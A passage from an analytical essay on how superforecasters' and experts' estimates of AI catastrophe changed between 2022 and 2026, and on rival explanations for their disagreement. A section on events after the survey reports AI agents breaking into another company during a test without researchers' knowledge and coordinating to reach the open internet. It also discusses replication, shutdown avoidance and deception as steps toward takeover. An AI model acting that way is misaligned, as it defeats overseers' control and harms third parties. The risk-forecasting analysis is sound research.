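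Other LEAP forecasts also proved too cautious. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. He had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

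The experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

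Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment so far. Still, the rise in the superforecasters' forecasts between Waves 1 and 8 makes sense if they had been surprised again, because they had started with lower expectations than the experts and so had more to correct after the same results.

### The catastrophe estimates, 2022 and 2026

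Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question that allows a comparison with the XPT. FRI asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using the same death threshold as the XPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' estimates assuming either slow or rapid AI progress. Neither set matches the 2022 question, which didn't specify a pace. FRI's September post gives the experts' medians without either assumption as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians come second-hand from a report of a Bloomberg article on the Greek news site insider.gr, but the report's figures for the experts agree with FRI's.

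The table sets these against the 2022 medians from Hadshar.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters 2022 | Superforecasters 2026 | Experts 2022 | Experts 2026 | Ratio of odds 2022 | Ratio of odds 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 35 | 3.0 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The gap is smaller in 2026 for every date, whichever way one measures it. For 2100 it fell from 9.9 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio of odds fell by a factor of about 2.9. That factor splits into two parts:

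2.9 ≈ 1.13 (rise in the superforecasters' odds) × 2.59 (fall in the experts' odds)

The superforecasters account for very little of the narrowing. If the 2026 experts had given 12%, as the 2022 experts did, the ratio of odds would have fallen only from 6.3 to 5.5. Similarly, for 2050, the superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of 1.21, while the experts' fell by a factor of 2.58. It would be accurate to say that the two groups' estimates of AI catastrophe had converged, but most readers would take that to mean that the superforecasters had moved to the experts' view.

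The exception is 2030, for which the superforecasters' estimate rose tenfold while the experts' hardly changed. The implied annual risk rose more, because the October 2022 forecasts covered just over eight years and the June 2026 forecasts covered about four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the superforecasters' annual figure rose about eighteenfold and the experts' rose by about half.

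This looks more like the first part of the claim, that base-rate reasoners raised their estimates of AI risk after seeing language models. But the change is from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a range where answers depend heavily on rounding and on how people handle tiny probabilities. LEAP and the XPT also used different groups of superforecasters, although some people may have been in both. Shorter timelines alone could also produce this pattern, since they raise a risk estimate most for the nearest date.

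### Why the 2026 experts gave lower figures

The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, but FRI recruited the two groups of experts in different ways and from different fields. If the XPT attracted unusually worried specialists, as several participants suspected, a broader panel would give a lower median even if nobody's views had changed.

The estimates for catastrophe from any cause help test this. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports 2022 medians for 2100 of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. LEAP's experts gave 10%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 8% for everything else among the 2022 experts and 5% among LEAP's in 2026. This is crude, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and the 20% came from experts in all the tournament's fields. But it suggests that LEAP's experts are less worried about disasters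 in general than the 2022 experts were, which news about AI would not explain. Their AI figure is lower by a larger factor than the remainder, so a general difference in outlook may not fully explain it.

Their expectations about economic growth also resemble those of the XPT's superforecasters more than those of its AI experts. In 2022, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In Wave 10, FRI asked about growth in the rich economies in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected growth of 5% that year and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The figures aren't equivalent, because a single year offers far fewer chances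 of extreme growth than eight decades do. Even so, most of these experts expected growth well below explosive levels while assuming that AI could match or surpass the best humans.

The AI Impacts surveys also give no sign that AI specialists in general became less worried after 2022. Their median risk estimate stayed at 5% in 2023 and rose to 10% in 2024. But AI Impacts asked a different question, and its last round was well before Wave 9, so estimates may have fallen later. Some experts may also have been reassured, as were some worried participants in the 2023 debate, who lowered their estimates because governments had responded better than they expected. Still, the change of experts is the simpler explanation and probably accounts for most of the fall.

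Some specialists are still highly worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is more than 30 times the LEAP experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030, and it is for a much worse outcome, although his deadline is about six years later. An argument-driven forecaster like him is therefore much further from the superforecasters than the median LEAP expert is.

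Superforecasters could also give a low number without any reliable way of arriving at it. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP, argues that estimates of extinction risk have no validated model or method behind them and may be no more than guesses. He thinks LEAP as a whole is extremely valuable, because he objects to this kind of question rather than to forecasting. Much of his objection also applies to estimates of the risk of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, which is also without precedent in modern times. Superforecasters will learn within a few years how well they predicted programming records and company revenue, but not catastrophe by 2100.

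### How much the pace of progress matters

The scenario questions in Wave 9 show how much of the experts' worry depends on powerful AI arriving soon. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no scenario | Experts, rapid progress |
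|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. Shorter timelines would therefore lead these experts to expect greater danger from AI, as well as to expect it sooner.

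According to insider.gr, both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters at about 5% by 2100, half the experts' 10%. Both groups would be assuming that extremely capable AI exists by 2030, so disagreement about when it will arrive can't explain the remaining difference.

The limit on updating also gives a rough ceiling on how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Someone who gives a 0.3% risk by 2030 overall, and 1% if progress is rapid, can give rapid progress at most a 30% chance (0.3 divided by 1). The ceiling is rough because this calculation treats the medians as one person's answers.

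FRI had asked about the three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) more directly in Wave 1, but misdescribed the answers in its report. It asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

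The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can be very different from the chance that most panellists will choose it. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that most will choose "rapid". Another panellist would also answer 23% if they thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would.

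A reader pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the blogger titotal published a fuller explanation and discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to comments on FRI's launch post, FRI then corrected both the report and the post. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The error does not affect the catastrophe estimates, because Wave 9 told people to assume a scenario instead of asking how likely it was. It also does not affect the 80% figure for AGI, because that question asked for a probability. However, the question was how likely a majority of the panel would be to agree that AGI exists, and panellists may disagree for years about whether a given system meets the definition.

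The same reader thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI by 2030. A commenter who had recommended a major grant to FRI replied that most of the abilities in it were close to what AI could already do in 2025. If the reader was right, the experts' 2% for slow progress applies to a world with a good deal of progress, and they might give a lower figure if AI stalled.

### Superforecasters worry more about smaller disasters

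Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both superforecasters and experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

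The superforecasters therefore thought AI was more likely than the experts did to kill dozens of people, and less likely to kill hundreds of millions. An AI catastrophe would also count as one of the smaller events, so dividing one estimate by the other gives the chance that the worst such event by 2050 is a catastrophe, if there is one at all:

Superforecasters: 0.88% / 70% ≈ 1.3%

Experts: 2% / 62% ≈ 3.2%

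They disagree about how far the harm would spread. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report differed from him most on the same point, doubting that a trillion-dollar disaster would keep growing until people permanently lost control. Some LEAP forecasters said they expected warning events to trigger protective measures before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

It also fits the earlier pattern of closer agreement on risks where there are past cases to count. Industrial accidents, crashes and cyberattacks have all caused serious harm before, so someone reasoning from base rates can start with how often they happen and adjust for the growing use of AI.

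Estimates for events of this size still depend on how a survey divides them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks separately in late 2025. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

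If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such outcome by 2030 would be 85%. LEAP's experts implied only about a 16% chance of their smaller event by 2031 (62% multiplied by a quarter), even though it required 50 deaths rather than a million. The Delphi risks overlap, and some, such as inequality and unemployment, could cause large losses without any single event. People may also give higher figures when they consider one named risk at a time, as they did when AI Impacts named loss of control as the cause of extinction.

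### What happened after the survey closed

The panellists answered Wave 9 just before unusually relevant evidence about AI risk emerged in summer 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had coordinated to reach the open internet. The L.A. Times puts the number at 700.

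Wave 9 closed on 10 June, and Wave 10, which asked about AI's possible benefits, closed on 7 July. Both closed before the disclosures, so the figures in this section can't show how either group reacted to them.

The sceptics in the 2023 debate said that evidence of autonomous replication would raise their estimates, and these break-ins are closer to that than any test score. That the agents acted together against a real company is some evidence of the relevant abilities, but it does not show that a model can keep itself running against people's wishes. Nothing suggests the incident came near 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A superforecaster who had already given such an event a 70% chance might see the break-in as roughly what they expected.

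Public reaction could push estimates down. The forecasters who expected warning events to bring protective measures now had a possible example of such an event. By mid-September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slower pace. The US government had intervened earlier for other reasons. On 12 June, two days after Wave 9 closed, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Experts and superforecasters had both given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. FRI did not count the June order as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

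FRI has one set of forecasts from after the incidents, which came from AI models. On 10 September 2026, it asked four leading language models for the probability of an AI catastrophe of the same size. Their median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with 0.3%, 2% and 5% for LEAP's experts. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

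FRI published no forecasts from the same four models before the break-ins, so we can't tell whether the summer's events raised the figures. The figures may partly reflect earlier surveys. The models gave 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, close to the XPT's 2022 medians of 12% among AI experts and 20% among experts as a whole. The tournament's results have been public since 2023, so the models may well have learned them in training.

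## What the pattern implies about trust in argument and trust in base rates

Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI came to match experts' dates, but their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 hardly rose. The disposition hypothesis attributes such patterns to lasting differences in how much people trust abstract argument. Stated that loosely, it fits almost any result, so it needs a more specific form that evidence could contradict.

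### A version that could fail

Suppose the argument for AI catastrophe has four steps: people build AI that outperforms them at most tasks, it has goals its makers did not intend, it gains the power to pursue those goals, and people fail to stop it. Assuming the earlier steps have happened, a worrier gives each step an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. When a step visibly comes true, both raise their estimate for it to 100%.

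| Steps seen so far | Worrier's risk | Sceptic's risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.16% | 256 |
| One | 51% | 0.8% | 64 |
| Two | 64% | 4% | 16 |

The first visible step raises the worrier's estimate by a quarter and the sceptic's fivefold. For language models, the hypothesis therefore predicts that:

1. Base-rate reasoners raise their risk estimates once a step becomes visible, and raise them more the more they had doubted it.
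2. Argument-driven forecasters raise theirs less, because they expected the step.
3. The two sides go on disagreeing about the steps nobody has observed.

The same pattern would appear if two people merely held different opinions about AI. The disposition hypothesis adds that the sceptic's estimates are low because only argument supports the steps. If so, he should also be wary of unobserved steps in arguments about other subjects, and a working system should change his estimates more than an essay does. The hypothesis is doubtful if base-rate reasoners don't revise their estimates after observing steps they had doubted, or if the same person trusts long arguments on one subject but not on another.

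### Evidence for a difference in trust

The best evidence comes from the 2023 debate between sceptics and worriers. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Blake, a sceptic, telling an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Gus, another sceptic, had discussed thought experiments at length in college and had come to distrust them. Both attitudes are about a way of reasoning, and Gus's seems to predate his views on AI.

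The points of disagreement also fit this pattern. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report differed from him most over whether a disaster would keep spreading, and LEAP's superforecasters differed from its experts on the same point. In both cases, the superforecasters' estimates drop below the others' at about the point where past events stop being much help for forecasting.

However, Carlsmith's reviewers also gave 58% to his premise that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, compared with his own 40%. This is one of the most theoretical steps in the argument, so people with a general distrust of theory should have rated it lower. The reviewers had already given it 50% two months before ChatGPT was released.

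The sceptics' predictions about their own reactions are also mixed. The median sceptic expected to raise their risk estimate tenfold if evaluators found that AI models could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a model deceiving human experts over a sustained period, which would demonstrate another step fairly directly. Blake, a sceptic, gave this a 10% chance by 2030 and would raise their estimate from 0.20% to only 0.22% if it happened. Ash, another sceptic, would go from 0.10% to 0.12% if an AI, without being asked, wrote and released software that was better at writing AI. On many of the questions, sceptics said they would not change their estimates at all.

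Some concerned participants gave reasons specific to AI for departing from base rates. Wesley told Blake that reference classes were "less appropriate in this domain" and less useful there than they usually are in forecasting. Someone with that view presumably still uses reference classes on other topics, and several of the concerned participants had good records on ordinary forecasting questions. They may have relied on long arguments about AI only because they believed nothing else was available.

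If the two sides trusted argument differently, their public arguments might also look different. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, and sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of these types. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises, an average of 5.85 against 5.47 for optimistic ones.

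Koçak and colleagues' most detailed pairing is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. LeCun argues that new technologies have always brought countermeasures, but he also predicts that everyone will have a personal AI assistant clever enough to block manipulation by other AI. Yampolskiy argues by analogy with perpetual motion machines, but he also relies on the observation that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Both men combine historical evidence with speculation about machines that do not exist.

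This is evidence against a difference in how people argue, at least in public, but weaker evidence against a difference in what convinces them. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what speakers said and the premises they left unstated, and a guest may give listeners different reasons from the ones that persuaded him.

The larger problem for the hypothesis is that the sceptics already thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and this is the step that language models made visible. Becoming certain of it would hardly raise their risk estimate. Superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2100 did change very little, from 2.13% in the XPT to 2.4% in LEAP, but several other explanations also predict a small change.

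### Different starting points, same rule

The simplest alternative explanation is that people began with different probabilities and all updated correctly, with no difference in what they trust. The size of each person's revision would then depend on how much the news surprised them. People who expected slower progress should change their forecast dates most, but their risk estimates should change only to the extent that progress affects the danger.

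The XPT and LEAP are typical of much of the record. Superforecasters in the XPT gave lower probabilities than the experts did to AI results that later occurred, and LEAP's superforecasters then raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as LEAP's experts did.

But surprise about AI progress doesn't explain who worries. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had compared the third of XPT participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found hardly any short-run questions on which their median forecasts were far apart. This also weakens the disposition hypothesis's second prediction, that worriers didn't change their risk estimates because they had expected the progress. The XPT's experts did expect somewhat more of it than the superforecasters, perhaps because they knew the field better, but the most worried participants as a group don't seem to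 have expected more than the least worried.

The starting points that matter must then be about later steps, such as what goals AI systems will have and whether people will manage to control them. Chatbots and mathematics medals are weak evidence about those steps, so correct updating would leave both sides roughly where they were on risk. That matches the findings but doesn't explain much, because saying that people started from different numbers mostly restates the disagreement. The disposition hypothesis is one attempt to explain those numbers.

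### A fragile or a resilient world

In the XPT, people who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and pandemics. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the common factor might be a belief about how fragile the world is, especially about whether regulators and other institutions respond well to danger. Someone with little faith in these institutions would expect any large shock to escalate, whatever they thought of abstract argument.

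A simple version of this idea splits each risk in two:

risk = chance of a dangerous shock × chance that the world fails to contain it

If experts and superforecasters agreed about the shocks and differed only over containment, the ratio between their estimates should be about the same for every danger. The XPT's medians for extinction by 2100 are a rough test of this.

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
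|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 | 0.4 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 1.0 |

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the gap between the groups was much more pronounced for AI than for other risks. That is true in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap for AI is close to the one for nuclear war and far below the one for engineered pathogens, so the disagreement over AI may not be unusual. But ratios ranging from 1 to 100 are hard to explain by a single difference over containment, even allowing for how unreliable a figure like 0.01% is.

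The nuclear, AI and pathogen rows also use different experts, each group answering about its own field. People who fear a danger may be more likely to study it, which would produce high ratios without any shared belief about fragility. The correlation across individual participants is better evidence of such a belief, but it has at least two other possible causes. Effective altruists have long discussed all three risks together, so people who adopt a concern about one from that community may adopt the others too. The dangers are also linked. Karger noted that a war between major powers could speed up investment in AI, and that better AI could increase biological risk. Someone who became convinced that AI was dangerous would therefore have reason to raise their estimate for pandemics too.

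Three worriers lowered their estimates in 2023 because of the political response to AI. One wrote that it now seemed somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. A belief about fragility explains these changes better than the other accounts do, because the political response is evidence about containment, and such evidence can arrive at the same time as a more powerful model.

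### Disagreement about timing

The two sides in the 2023 debate gave similar probabilities that AI would do something terrible within a thousand years. They may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about when it will come. If so, anything that shortens the sceptics' timelines should raise their estimate of the risk before 2100.

The median superforecaster's date for advanced AI was 2060 in the XPT and 2047 in LEAP. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely in every year after advanced AI arrives. There are then 53 dangerous years left before 2100 instead of 40, and the risk should rise accordingly:

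2.13% × 53 / 40 ≈ 2.8%

LEAP's superforecasters gave 2.4%, and differences between the two surveys could easily explain the shortfall. The calculation still shows how little a 13-year change in the date can alter the estimate.

When panellists assumed rapid AI progress to 2030 in LEAP's scenario questions, the experts' odds of catastrophe by 2100 were still about 2.1 times the superforecasters', the same ratio as without that assumption. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive therefore seems to explain almost none of the remaining gap between the two groups.

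The timing explanation could still hold. The median sceptic in 2023 expected powerful AI to take centuries to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, so an earlier date for powerful AI matters little unless the later stages also move closer. Language models could in principle persuade sceptics that those stages are closer, for instance by spreading through the economy faster than earlier technologies did, but forecast dates for AGI don't show whether sceptics have been persuaded.

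So part of the dispute over 2100 is probably about how quickly power passes to machines after they become capable.

### Who becomes an expert

Selection could produce much of the gap even if everyone reasons the same way. Imagine 1,000 students who trust argument equally. They all read the case for AI risk, and 20 find it convincing because of chance, mood or the people around them. Those 20 go into AI safety and the rest do other things. A survey would then show that all the "AI safety experts" are worried and that few other people are.

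FRI's 2023 debate involved the plainest kind of selection, since FRI chose participants for their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a milder sign of selection. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

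Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not having read the literature. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the literature accounts for about 5% of the variation in scepticism. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

A group's average can change when its recruitment changes, even if nobody revises an estimate. This selection effect is the most likely reason the experts' estimate fell from 12% in the XPT to 5% in LEAP. It can't explain the rises in expected impact between LEAP's first and eighth waves, because FRI compared the same people's answers.

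Before ChatGPT, little besides the arguments drew people into AI safety, so the field may also have selected for people whom arguments persuade. If so, people who joined after 2022 should include more who needed to see a working system first, and "AI safety expert" is becoming a worse proxy for argument-driven reasoning every year.

### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Timelines after language models | Risk by 2100 | Revisions by individuals |
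|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in argument | Base-rate reasoners' dates move most | Sceptics' estimates rise if they had doubted the visible step; a gap remains | Sceptics respond to demonstrations; worriers change little |
| Different starting points | Dates move most for people who were most surprised | Little change if the dispute is about later steps | Size depends on surprise; direction can be up or down |
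| Fragile or resilient world | No particular change | Moves with evidence about how society responds | People who become less worried point to institutions |
| Timing | Dates converge | Sceptics' estimates rise if the later stages also come sooner | Each person's risk by 2100 follows their dates |
| Selection | Averages change with recruitment | Averages change with recruitment | None needed |
| **Findings** | Superforecasters went from 14 years later than experts to 3 years earlier | Superforecasters 2.13% to 2.4%; experts 12% to 5% | Some rose and some fell; dates and risk often moved separately |

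The findings for timelines and risk compare different people in 2022 and 2026, so they can't rule out much, and no explanation in the table fails outright on them. The column for individuals separates the explanations better. The people in it who became less worried are the hardest to explain under the disposition hypothesis.

### People who became less worried

In the months just after GPT-4, six of the eleven worriers in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates and none raised them. If these argument-driven forecasters had only been waiting for confirmation, good language models should have left their estimates unchanged or pushed them up slightly. The odds implied by the worriers' median fell by a factor of 1.33, while those implied by the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2, so the worriers moved slightly further.

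These people may still have trusted argument, because someone who reasons in steps can learn that one step is less likely than she thought. The worriers who cited new political attention to AI had become more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system. Matthew Barnett thought GPT-4 had shown that machines could grasp human values, which bears on whether developers can specify the right goals. Another of the six changed their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived, so a base rate influenced someone on the worried side.

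The hypothesis can still fit these cases if it covers only what kind of reasoning people find convincing, and does not predict that argument-driven forecasters change their estimates less. But that prediction was a large part of its appeal, since it explained why worriers appeared steady while others changed their minds. Without it, the hypothesis allows worriers' estimates to rise, fall or stay the same after the same event, so it explains much less about the years since 2022.

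### A new method or a new trend

The superforecasters' earlier dates for some AI milestones could mean that they have come to accept the worriers' way of thinking, or only that they have extrapolated a different trend.

The outside view covers at least two rules of thumb, which give very different answers about AI. One is to predict that things will stay as they are, and the other is to predict that the current trend will continue. On the 38 XPT questions that had closed by 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, and the result may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation. (Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules.)

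Superforecasters who learned from this would rely more on trends. They would expect AI to reach test scores and complete programming tasks sooner, but they would have no reason to change their minds about whether AI will have dangerous goals, because there is no trend data on that. LEAP's results mostly fit this pattern, except that the superforecasters' very low estimate for 2030 rose.

A change in forecasters' method would show up in estimates that can't be extrapolated from a trend, such as the chance of catastrophe once AI surpasses people. There is no good earlier figure to compare with the superforecasters' 5% under rapid progress. The closest is the 1% chance of human extinction that the XPT's superforecasters gave assuming AGI by 2070, but extinction is far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, the outcome behind the 5% figure. On the evidence so far, a new trend is a simpler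 explanation than a change of method.

Trust in trends doesn't divide neatly between the camps either. Two of the worriers in the 2023 debate, Xander and Pascal, listed extrapolating trends in language models and computing power among their side's best arguments. One of Field's respondents, asked what was wrong with a passage about AI risk, complained that it extrapolated "naively from a graph". That person rejected an argument for worry because it relied on a trend, which is nearly the opposite of what the disposition hypothesis would predict for a sceptic.

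### Whether arguments move people

The hypothesis implies that arguments should persuade some people, while others should remain unpersuaded until they see a demonstration. Two studies measured people's views just before and just after they encountered an argument.

Field ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. The passages were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the programmer Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became very slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the alarming passages did not clearly raise concern more than the *WIRED* article did.

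Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold settled worldviews. The experiment was probably too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two passages would be:

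1.19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × √(2/22) ≈ 0.23 points

A passage would have stood out only if it had moved people nearly half a point more than the *WIRED* article did. Few five-minute readings change professionals' opinions of their own field that much, whatever their attitude to argument.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a longer exposure. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026 about why advanced AI could cause extinction. A moderator then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

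| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers moved most, although the groups had similar estimates at the start of the evening. Ordinary updating predicts this, because an argument is new information only to people who have not heard it. The experts at Harvard did not respond to an argument they already knew. Worriers may have done the same in 2023, because a forecaster who had expected GPT-4 would have had no reason to respond to it. Neither reaction is evidence of how much these people trust arguments in general.

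The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are probably easier to persuade of the risk. Some may have raised their answers because they could tell what the evening was for. Everyone in the room had also lived through more than three years of ChatGPT and its successors. An argument that works on such an audience might have failed in 2021, when listeners had seen much less of what AI could do.

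Neither study showed anyone a working system, so neither tested whether a demonstration would have done more. The 2025 laboratory trial of language models comes closest to a real demonstration, and more of the panel members who learned its results lowered their risk estimates than raised them. Demonstrations can evidently change minds, but the panel did not also hear an argument of similar strength, and FRI did not sort the panel members by how much they trust arguments.

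### From groups to individuals

The disposition hypothesis is that a person who distrusts abstract argument will respond to visible evidence differently from a person who trusts such argument. This is a claim about individuals, but the evidence for it comes mostly from groups, and a pattern across groups can be the reverse of the pattern among the people in them.

Suppose that 20 of 100 superforecasters and 70 of 100 experts trust abstract argument, and that every superforecaster starts with a risk estimate of 1%. After ChatGPT makes the news, the 20 superforecasters who trust argument read the case for AI risk for the first time and double their estimates, while nobody else changes theirs. The superforecasters' average rises from 1% to 1.2%, and the experts' average stays the same. The group with less trust in argument has moved towards the experts' higher average, as the hypothesis predicts,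 but only the members who trust argument changed their estimates.

Group averages can also understate a real effect. If people in the same two groups who distrust argument raise their estimates by one percentage point after a demonstration, and those who trust it don't change theirs, the superforecasters' average rises by 0.8 points and the experts' by 0.3. The half-point difference between the groups is only half the true difference between the two kinds of people, because each group contains both.

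Experts and superforecasters also differ in other ways, such as their knowledge of the field and their ties to effective altruism. Comparing the two groups can't show which of these differences was responsible, even with thousands more people in each.

Each existing study measures only part of what is needed to test the hypothesis. Koçak and colleagues recorded how people argue but did not follow their estimates over time. LEAP follows the same people's estimates but groups them by occupation and forecasting record, and such labels can predict an individual's view badly. Eli Lifland, for example, is a superforecaster who put the risk at about 50% before ChatGPT. Rosenberg and colleagues observed both reasoning and revisions over eight weeks, but only in 22 people chosen for their opinions, and they did not measure how much each person trusted argument. Rosenberg and colleagues also say they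 do not know why some people default to theory and others to reference classes.
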